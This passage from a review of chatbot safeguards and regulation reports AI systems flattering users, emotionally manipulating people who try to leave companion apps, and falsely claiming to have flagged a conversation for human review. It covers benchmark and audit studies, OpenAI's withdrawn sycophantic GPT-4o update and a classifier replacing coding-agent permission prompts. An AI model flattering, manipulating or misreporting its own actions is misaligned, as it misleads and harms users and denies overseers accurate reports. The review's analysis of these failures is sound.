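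Half of the design compared people who saw the chart with people who saw only definitions of the traits. Those who saw the chart did not revise their instructions more often, produce chatbots with different traits, or feel better able to predict unwanted behaviour. They made their trait predictions before seeing it, so the experiment did not test whether the chart improved their accuracy. They did trust their chatbot more. Although they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, more trust without safer choices is a poor result for a safeguard. The increase in trust was only just significant (*p* = 0.042) among several outcomes, so it may not recur.

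The preview might work better if it suggested a change, such as a sentence to add when sycophancy was high. It could also help a company check its own chatbots for traits that New York and California restrict. The chart's users would then be professionals with a legal reason to act on it.

### Assessing safeguards before and after release

Of the two states, only California requires evidence about the product as a whole. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that lets children use it must evaluate the risks of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The operator can therefore choose a safeguard that suits its product, whereas a compulsory notice would look much the same in a maths tutor and a simulated romantic partner.

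SB 1119 also requires operators to test their interfaces with representative samples of children and parents by the start of 2028 and every two years after that. The tests must show that people can find and use the safety features. In ISO's terms, this is largely a usability test. The AI label in the political experiment would have done well on such a test, because almost everyone saw and remembered it, but it had no effect. A child might likewise find and understand a reminder but carry on as before.

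The law's audit requirement comes closer to measuring protection. An outside auditor must describe the operator's safeguards and document the testing done to see whether they work. The first audits are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could spare many small companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, so other companies and lawmakers may never learn that an operator found its reminders ineffective.

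### The case against the new rules

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published the report in August, before California and New York passed their stricter laws. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other recent tragedies call for effective regulation, but advises against content restrictions, age checks for all users, time limits set by law, "scapegoating" sycophancy, and using warning labels to teach users about harm. Nearly 100 state bills had been introduced, and Ambrose also fears a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children.

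Ambrose would rather give parents better tools, including time limits and content filters they choose. A parent could mark a device as a child's when setting it up, and apps would have to check for that mark, so chatbots would not need to collect more personal information. Ambrose also supports rules on conversations about suicide, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and disclosure of paid content.

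Supporters of the laws reply that companies should not be free to offer children a dangerous product. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends New York's bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children and to hold operators accountable. The New York State Senate says the bill's sponsor developed it with the attorney general and Common Sense Media, using current research on AI companions. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote SB 1119 call it necessary for keeping children safe as chatbots spread. These statements explain the laws' purpose but do not show that the chosen features will achieve it.

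The evidence on warning labels partly supports Ambrose. A notice that a chatbot is an AI did not limit persuasion, but disclosures of purpose and well-timed warnings did better and should not be dismissed because the notice failed. The disclosure of paid content that Ambrose recommends has weaker support, since "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce steering in the shopping study. It may still be worth having for the sake of honesty, but that reason also applies to the AI notice.

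California's SB 1119 lets parents change its one-hour and two-hour limits, so both sides of the dispute over time limits accept parental control. They disagree about what should happen when parents do nothing. SB 1119 keeps the limits in place by default to protect those children, but a 17-year-old whose parent never links an account cannot lift the two-hour limit, even to finish an essay.

Age checks also burden adults. California lets operators avoid them by giving everyone most of the protections designed for children. Operators that don't do this must rely on an age signal from the device or app store, or on another approved method when no signal is available. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposed rules would allow facial analysis and government identification. S9051B requires operators to offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or does not use government identification,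 and generally to delete the information immediately. Ambrose's device setting would collect less information, but it protects a child only if a parent turns it on.

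## Studies and cases of AI products in use

California will let companies keep most of each chatbot audit confidential, so public evidence on AI products comes largely from outsiders who test them, collect users' conversations or investigate failures. Their studies cover what laboratory experiments usually leave out, such as a company's hidden instructions to its model and months of use. But the studies seldom have a control group, so it is often hard to tell whether the interface, the model or the organisation caused a result.

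Repeated laboratory sessions can close part of the gap between experiments and regular use. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of companion apps talk to a plain study chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Single-session experiments, which include most of those on warnings and disclosures, may therefore miss much of what regular users experience.

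### Dark patterns in models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google on the same 660 prompts, which were written to elicit manipulative behaviour. Three of those models then judged all the answers.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
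| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation or advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly | 13% |

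The overall average was 48%, with individual models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the test prompts invite bad behaviour. Some categories don't fit the idea of a dark pattern well. A summary that changes a text's meaning may just be a bad summary, and a model that writes misinformation on request is doing what the user wants.

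*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%. User retention remained very common, at 75% in English, while anthropomorphisation fell to 2%.

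The lower average does not show that models improved. Llama 3 70B, an open model that anyone can download in the same form, scored 61% on the original test and 30% in English on the new one, so the tests must differ a good deal. The new test uses different prompts and judges, adds categories, and leaves out cases where a model refused to answer on safety grounds. Comparisons within one test are safer. In the original, models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that developers' training choices matter.

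Both benchmarks test models rather than finished products. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. These instructions can matter a great deal because developers train models to prioritize them over what the user says. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), more than 10,000 websites already use chatbot plug-ins from outside suppliers. Instructions like those in the e-book experiment could make any of these chatbots push particular products, and testing the model alone would not detect this.

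### Dark patterns in companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is a study of dark patterns in five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script to create accounts, explore the menus, and buy and then cancel subscriptions. Others watched recordings of these sessions and marked every dark pattern they saw.

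Researchers found 87 cases of missing, unclear or misleading information, 100 cases of skewed choices and 89 other dark patterns. Just over half of the skewed choices made one option more prominent, often with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. Paradot displayed a notice that a character was forming memories, then showed a sales pitch when the user clicked to see them. Companies made these interface decisions for commercial reasons, and a better model would not change them.

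The apps' human-like features came from both the interface and the model. Of 171 examples, the researchers traced 67 to the interface, such as Replika's diary of what a character supposedly did while the user was away. Another 84 appeared in content the model generated, and 20 could have come from either. A rule that covered only the screen or only the model's output would miss many of these examples. The counts do not measure harm, and a larger app gives researchers more to mark.

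### Replies to users' goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer systems. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which is when a company that earns money from longer use has most reason to intervene.

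Researchers audited six companion apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

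The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, which would lower it to 31%. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it expressed hurt at being abandoned, pressed for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, it acted as if it could physically stop the user, for instance by grabbing an arm.

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to its purpose. That is plausible, but business models do not fully explain how often each app manipulated users, since Chai carried advertisements and still did so less often than Replika, which had none. Users also write Character.ai's characters, so a clingy reply there may come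 from the character's description. An outside audit cannot separate the description's effect from that of the model's training or the company's instructions.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

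| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

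All five tactics delayed people from leaving, but enjoyment of the conversation did not explain the delay. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain why they wrote more after every tactic, though not why they stayed longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. When the chatbot role-played grabbing an arm, one person offered to come back after 8 pm. A company that tracked only the number of messages and minutes would count all of these replies as engagement.

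The most effective tactic was the "one more thing" reply, and people who read it were no more likely to want to leave the app than those who read a neutral reply. Needy and coercive replies, however, put people off. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one. This conclusion is tentative because participants rated an imaginary app, and the researchers did not observe anyone leaving a real one. In the chat experiment, too, people said goodbye because the researchers told them to.

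In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. Neither duration is comparable to a relationship of several months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. When one woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it replied that it would kill itself if she went. Another user had created the companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The persona, the model that acted it out and the platform that allowed the exchange all contributed to this reply.

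In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for "emotional overreliance", meaning dependence on an AI for comfort that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, rather than acceptance of wrong answers. Signs of it appeared in 63% of the histories but in only about 10% of users' messages, and visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories. The donors volunteered, and some harms leave no trace in a chat, so the figures may not apply to users in general. Nguyen and colleagues recommend safeguards that respond to recurring patterns instead of single messages.

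### ChatGPT's flattering update

A chatbot can also become manipulative because its developer tries to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the chatbot's hidden instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

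OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

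Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model and then as a reason to release it. If people tend to approve of flattery, relying on their approval at both stages removes a chance to catch a model that flatters them.

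The interface, the model and the organisation all contributed to the flattery. The thumbs buttons collected users' approval, training on that approval made the model flatter them, and managers gave users' ratings more weight than testers' doubts. OpenAI's remedies mostly concern its own procedures. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user ratings are good.

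This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how much flattery increased. Several things changed at once, so the thumbs signal's contribution cannot be determined from this case. The changes could have reached a large audience, as OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It acknowledged that one default could not suit them all.

### Warmth and reliability

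A controlled experiment suggests that making a chatbot warmer can make it less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), summarising the version published in *Nature*, report that the warm models were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Reliability fell most when users expressed vulnerability, which is when many people would most want a chatbot to be kind.

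The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models respond that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might start by calling coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also checked whether retraining had simply damaged the models. According to The Decoder, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and safety. Two models trained to sound colder were at least as reliable as before. Instructing models to be warm, without any retraining, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

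In this experiment, a friendly tone changed the content of the answers, so it is not purely an interface choice like a colour scheme. That gives some support to people who would fix the model first, because a disclaimer on the screen would leave the errors in place. It also means that a team choosing a persona by user ratings cannot assume that earlier accuracy tests still apply. The 30% figure is the largest loss, not the typical one, and the experiment does not rule out a training method that produces both warmth and accuracy.

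### A report that ChatGPT could not make

In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks in the belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Steven Adler, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the conversation of more than a million words with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

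When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

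Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcript. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, a second reply gave general information about AI errors and suggested clicking the thumbs-down button. He sent more evidence and again saw no sign that anyone had considered the details.

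The false promise was the model's failure, but the chat interface made it harder to detect. On an ordinary website, a user who submits a complaint sees a form and a confirmation, but a chatbot's claim to have filed a report looks the same whether or not it filed one. Designers could show genuine reports outside the conversation, with a reference number the user can check. Adler recommends giving the chatbot a current list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them accurately.

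Neither change would have fixed the support team's replies. Someone has to act on the messages that support receives, just as someone has to act on what the ward's review button sends. Adler also calls for companies to staff support teams properly, while acknowledging that OpenAI receives a huge number of questions.

One transcript cannot show how often this happens, but Brooks was not the only person misled by such claims. Adler describes another distressed user who, before his death in April 2025, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

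### Chayn's two tools

Rossi and colleagues recount that Chayn, a nonprofit for survivors of gender-based violence, launched a chatbot called Little Window in 2017 to answer questions and direct people to information on its website. Staff who reviewed the chat logs found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, despite notices to the contrary. Chayn took the chatbot offline in April 2020.

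Little Window predates today's fluent chatbots, so the mistake of taking it for a person probably had more to do with the chat format and users' distress than with a convincing model. The case also limits what we can conclude about AI notices from the experiment on political persuasion, because nearly all the participants in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, and people seeking urgent help may not know this.

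In 2025 Chayn launched Survivor AI, which helps people ask online platforms to take down images shared without consent. It uses a language model but has no chat feature. The interface sets out each step and shows which ones involve the model. Chayn uses calming colours to make people feel safe, so the tool can seem warm without simulating concern.

Removing the chat may also prevent problems that a clearer notice would not. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had identified as relevant to teenagers. They found that knowing a companion was artificial did not stop users from feeling guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it.

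Chayn's decision is a good example of an organisation reading its logs and acting on them, but it is weak evidence for the new design. Rossi and colleagues give no results for survivors who used Survivor AI, and one of them worked with Chayn on its AI guidelines. The two tools also do different jobs, so even results from a form for writing takedown requests would not establish whether people with open-ended questions would be better off without a chatbot.

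### Clinics, hospitals and child welfare

In professional settings, many failures come from a poor fit between a system and the place where people use it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected about a fifth of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. A rejection could mean a trip to a specialist, even for a patient whose eyes looked healthy to the nurse. Laboratory tests of the model's accuracy had not revealed these problems with lighting, equipment and referral rules.

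The main problem with an AI product is sometimes the model rather than the interface. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a threshold within the vendor's recommended range, the alert flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A clearer screen could not have identified those patients, but hospitals could have tested the alert on their own records before relying on it.

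Staff can also compensate for an incorrect score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas participants in many experiments on overreliance have little besides the AI's advice.

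*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined a tool used in routine care, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. A language model checked clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, much like the tiers on the invented ward screen. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics also worked to get staff to use the tool, so the result reflects the model, the interface and the organisation together.

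### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer, often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these prompts. Many people take such a high rate as evidence of habituation, where users see so many requests that they stop paying attention.

A 93% approval rate alone cannot show whether users have become habituated to approval prompts. If 93 of every 100 requests were safe, a user who judged each one correctly would approve 93%. Someone who approved 93% of requests at random would let through most of the dangerous ones. To measure habituation, a company would need to know how often people approve requests they should reject, and whether that share rises as they see more prompts.

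Asking about every routine action uses up users' time and patience, even if they are still paying attention. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model assesses actions, and the agent can carry out those classified as safe without asking the user. This leaves the user with fewer decisions to attend to, but the safeguard then depends on a second model, whose mistakes the user may never see.

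## What users, affected people and practitioners report

Researchers also ask people about their reasons and preferences, because approval rates and chat logs rarely show why people act as they do or what they would prefer. In one survey, chatbot users ranked privacy and freedom from bias above ease of use, and most wanted to know what instructions companies give their chatbots. Practitioners endorse similar values but say they lack the time and authority to act on them. These answers are good evidence of people's opinions and experiences but weaker evidence of which interfaces would serve them best.

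### Chatbot users

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) gathered 1,309 system prompts from official releases and popular online collections. They sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then showed real examples to 109 English-speaking users and asked how important each of thirteen values was for such prompts. The values came from research on value sensitive design.

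Participants rated privacy most important, with an average of 4.72 out of 5, and almost 80% called it extremely important. Freedom from bias (4.59) and human welfare (4.40) followed. Universal usability, which means everyone being able to use a system successfully, ranked in the middle at 3.81. Environmental sustainability and identity ranked last, though both averaged above 3.

People who rate each value separately can call everything important. When participants in another part of the survey could pick at most five values for each topic, freedom from bias overtook privacy. According to the paper's text, more than half of participants also chose trust on every topic, but its summary table lists human welfare and accountability instead. The survey therefore gives good support for the top two values but not for an exact order below them. Participants also chose from a ready-made list, which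 may have made familiar concerns such as privacy more prominent.

Participants disagreed more about what companies should do. About 68% definitely wanted to know about system prompts, 21% wanted this only in some situations, such as when a chatbot gives medical or financial advice, and 11% did not want it at all. Most (79%) wanted some influence over the prompts but differed on how much. A fifth wanted to set preferences, 15% wanted to choose among ready-made options, and only 8% wanted unrestricted editing. One participant said full editing would increase their trust in the system, while another wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

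About 73% of participants accepted that publishing system prompts could create security risks, but most still wanted some transparency. They thought the prompts could reduce bias but could also let companies introduce it.

Reading the instructions can make a difference, as it did in the UK experiment on political persuasion. But Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models did not follow system prompts consistently, so even an accurate copy of the prompt could mislead users about what the chatbot will do. Prompts also change quickly. Within one week in July 2025, xAI removed, restored and reworded instructions about whether Grok could be politically incorrect, so a prompt that a user had read at sign-up would have been outdated. In addition, 55% of participants wanted information when a system was updated.

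### People who contribute to AI without a direct contract

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. The paper defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. This group only partly overlaps with indirect stakeholders, because it includes people who build or use AI as well as people whose writing ends up in training data.

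Ajmani and colleagues describe three conditions for meaningful participation, each of which depends on the one before. People need enough information to decide whether to take part, a real opportunity to agree or refuse, and agency, meaning some power to affect the outcome.

The interviews show that people can meet one condition but not the next. A volunteer moderator, called Sabrina in the paper, knew that companies were training language models on her community's posts. She could stop contributing only by leaving the community, so she was informed but had not consented. Fiona, a paid content moderator, agreed to work that her employer described as slightly challenging, then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. The samples she had seen beforehand had not prepared her for this.

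Falen, a clinician who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, has more say. She can turn down a session that is too distressing and receive another. This simple feature lets her withdraw consent from one task without giving up the job.

Twelve interviews are enough to identify such problems but not to estimate how common they are. The researchers recruited through professional chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, which probably attracted people with strong views. The interviews also focused on contributing to AI rather than being subject to its decisions, so they offer little guidance on patients whose nurses read a risk score. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study closer to that situation, in which Stapleton and colleagues found that including parents in the design of child-welfare algorithms gave a fuller picture of how the algorithms could fail.

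### Users with disabilities

An interface can have a high average usability score even when a small group cannot use it at all. If 95 of 100 testers return a purchase through a chatbot but the five who use screen readers cannot, the shop can still report a 95% success rate.

Puri and Dixon (2026), in *Designing AI for Real Users*, argue that designers of retail AI often assume an "ideal user body and mind". Puri and Dixon work for Intertek, a testing and certification company. Their paper is a practitioners' commentary that draws on published audits and a seminar Dixon gave on sight loss, without new data from disabled users. It describes problems in three kinds of product:

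- **Virtual try-on:** the tool shows how glasses or clothes would look on the shopper, but often gives blind people no description of the image.
- **Personalised ranking:** the shop marks products as "recommended" or "limited time" with colours and badges that screen readers often cannot detect.
- **Customer service chatbots:** buttons lack labels, keyboard users get stuck, and screen readers fail to announce new messages.

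These problems can also defeat ethical safeguards. A blind shopper may hear promoted products first but not the label marking them as promoted. If a chatbot is the only way to get a refund or make a complaint, an inaccessible chat window leaves the shopper without redress, as well as making the shop harder to use. On the invented ward, a colour-blind nurse might similarly confuse red and amber rows if the screen did not also state the risk in words.

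Puri and Dixon blame accessibility problems in shops' AI more on commercial practice than on technical limits. They say shops buy ready-made AI components without requiring accessibility in the contract, then judge them by clicks and sales among the majority of customers. The European Accessibility Act has required online shops to be accessible since June 2025, but guidance on applying it to generative AI is still developing.

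Under a proposal called "front-end assurance", testers would check whether disabled people can complete tasks, understand explanations, override defaults and reach a human. Intertek could profit from selling such checks, but the idea is sensible and easy to test. A company could compare completion and error rates between people who use screen readers and people who do not. It would have to recruit enough disabled testers, because recorded data cannot show how someone would have managed with an interface they never used.

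### Practitioners' priorities

Pyae surveyed 120 people, mostly AI practitioners, for the 26-attribute framework and asked them to rate what makes AI human-centred. Fifteen of the attributes came from the most frequent terms in published definitions, and a panel of 15 experts helped select the other 11.

| Attribute | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Human values | 5.91 |
| Usability | 5.48 |
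| Human control | 5.38 |
| User involvement in design | 5.33 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 5.07 |
| Human emotions | 4.82 |

"Human values" came first among the survey's 26 attributes, and "stakeholder engagement" came 23rd. Practitioners may believe they can identify people's values without consulting them, or they may find engagement less practical. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. All 26 averages fall within about a point of one another, and some attributes overlap, since Pyae's definition of "human needs" includes usability, trust and ethics. The exact ranking is therefore not informative, although the large differences may be.

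Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and found that the public put more weight on transparency, accountability and privacy (reviewed in Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*). Teams that rely on their own priorities may therefore give these concerns too little attention.

### Obstacles inside companies

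Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found some progress. Early studies often described individual employees improvising checks for bias, while recent ones describe specialised jobs, internal policies and regular testing. The 26 practitioners Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw AI ethics becoming more important.

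Even so, more than 120 of the studies report that companies put responsible AI behind other AI development.

| Obstacle | What practitioners describe |
|---|---|
| Time | Launch schedules leave room only for superficial checks |
| Staff | Engineers go to product development first, and teams lack designers and policy specialists |
| Authority | Managers resist work that would delay a launch, and review boards are rare and often lack clear powers |
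| Incentives | Some employees avoid responsible AI work because other projects get more support |
| Metrics | Teams misunderstand fairness measures and lack good tests for harms in conversation, such as emotional manipulation |

Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to defend a model. Because fairness measures can conflict, as they did for COMPAS, a team that chooses one after seeing the results may be able to make a model look fair without improving it.

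Practitioners say that regulation and customer demand help them get resources. In some companies, work on explaining AI output gained support only when customers asked for it. Customer demand helps patients only if the hospital that buys the interface asks on their behalf. Arguments about reputation can also win support, but several studies warn that they encourage companies to publicise fairness work without dealing with the harm.

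These accounts agree so often that the shortage of time and support is probably real. But they come mostly from interviews, and practitioners may find it easier to blame managers than to admit their own mistakes. Only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments. Just nine included participants from Asia, and most covered older forms of machine learning. All the reviewers had also published studies that met the review's criteria, so the literature they assessed included their own work.

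### Participatory design

Participatory design lets the people who will live with a system help design it. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) traces the approach to Scandinavian workplaces. It gives participants more power than an ordinary interview study does. A designer can interview nurses about alarms and then decide alone, whereas in full participatory design the nurses help make the decision.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and Yang (2023) analysed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that stakeholders' say in the projects varied widely. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) summarises a four-level scale of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. At the "include" level, researchers draw up the options but participants can change them. At the "own" level, participants help design everything and have authority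 over the outcome.

Participation also varies by stage. For *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. People helped define the problem in 85 of them and evaluate the system in 57, but took part in design in only 24 and model development in nine. In industry, by contrast, Deng and colleagues found that companies usually involve users after settling the main features. The difference is understandable because Mushkani focused on public, civic and humanitarian projects and included only those with a documented way for people to influence decisions. The catalogue does not cover every participatory project, and its counts do not measure what changed as a result of participation.

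Commercial teams also consult people for narrower reasons than official guidance gives. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents, which recommended involving stakeholders to share power, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny, among other reasons. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The practitioners mostly involved stakeholders to improve the product for customers or comply with rules. The survey asked each person about a specific system they had worked on, which should have discouraged idealised answers. However, 99 respondents came from a paid research platform that could not filter directly for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied partly on people's own descriptions of their work.

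### Consultation for show

Critics call consultation for show "participation-washing". *Power to the People?* (2022) uses the term for efforts that misuse the name of participation, carry it out poorly, or use participants' voices to support aims already chosen. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that participation can be unpaid or unrecognised work. Sabrina's moderation fits this description, because it improved data for AI companies without giving her any influence over them.

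According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after a team has fixed its objectives and data. Suppose the hospital holds a workshop for relatives after signing a contract for a ward screen it cannot alter. If the relatives ask for a review button, the hospital cannot add one, but it can still truthfully report that it consulted families.

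*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) defines participation more strictly, as documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or its governance. The hospital's workshop would fail this standard, but so could a team that listens carefully and rejects a request for a good reason, such as a risk to other patients. A record of refusals and their reasons would help outsiders tell careful consultation from consultation for show.

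There is limited evidence that participation changes finished products. In the clearest example from Ajmani and colleagues' interviews, a researcher called Sean asked farmers what they needed, built an AI tool, revised it after they had used it and then released it. This is Sean's own account, and it does not include what the farmers changed. *Co-Producing AI* cites the WeBuildAI project as proof that repeated engagement can shape a system, but *The urban right to AI* lists the project's outcome as a prototype for allocating resources. A prototype can reflect participants' wishes without any company or public body adopting it.

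Chayn's withdrawal of its chatbot is better documented, but staff made that decision after reading users' conversations, not after a co-design workshop. Public pressure can also change what companies do. Neumann and colleagues report that some companies began publishing system prompts after outside criticism. Users had no formal role in the decision in either case.

Other attempts changed little or nothing. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but could not afford them or fit them into the schedule. Corbett and colleagues, whose review Ajmani and colleagues cite, found projects that tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Such failures may be underreported, since teams have little reason to publish them. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* proposed a database of failed participation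 so others could learn from it.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

Participants may sincerely ask for features they will not use. Most of Neumann and colleagues' participants wanted influence over system prompts, but the paper cites research showing that most people keep the default settings. This could mean that people care less about control than they say, or that companies hide the controls in menus. The survey measured preferences without giving anyone real settings to change, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

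People can prefer a design that serves them worse, as some intensive care nurses did with their monitors. A co-design workshop could reject a useful safeguard, such as cognitive forcing, because participants found it too complex. Users also cannot complain about manipulation they have not noticed, and most people in the barking dog experiment did not flag any.

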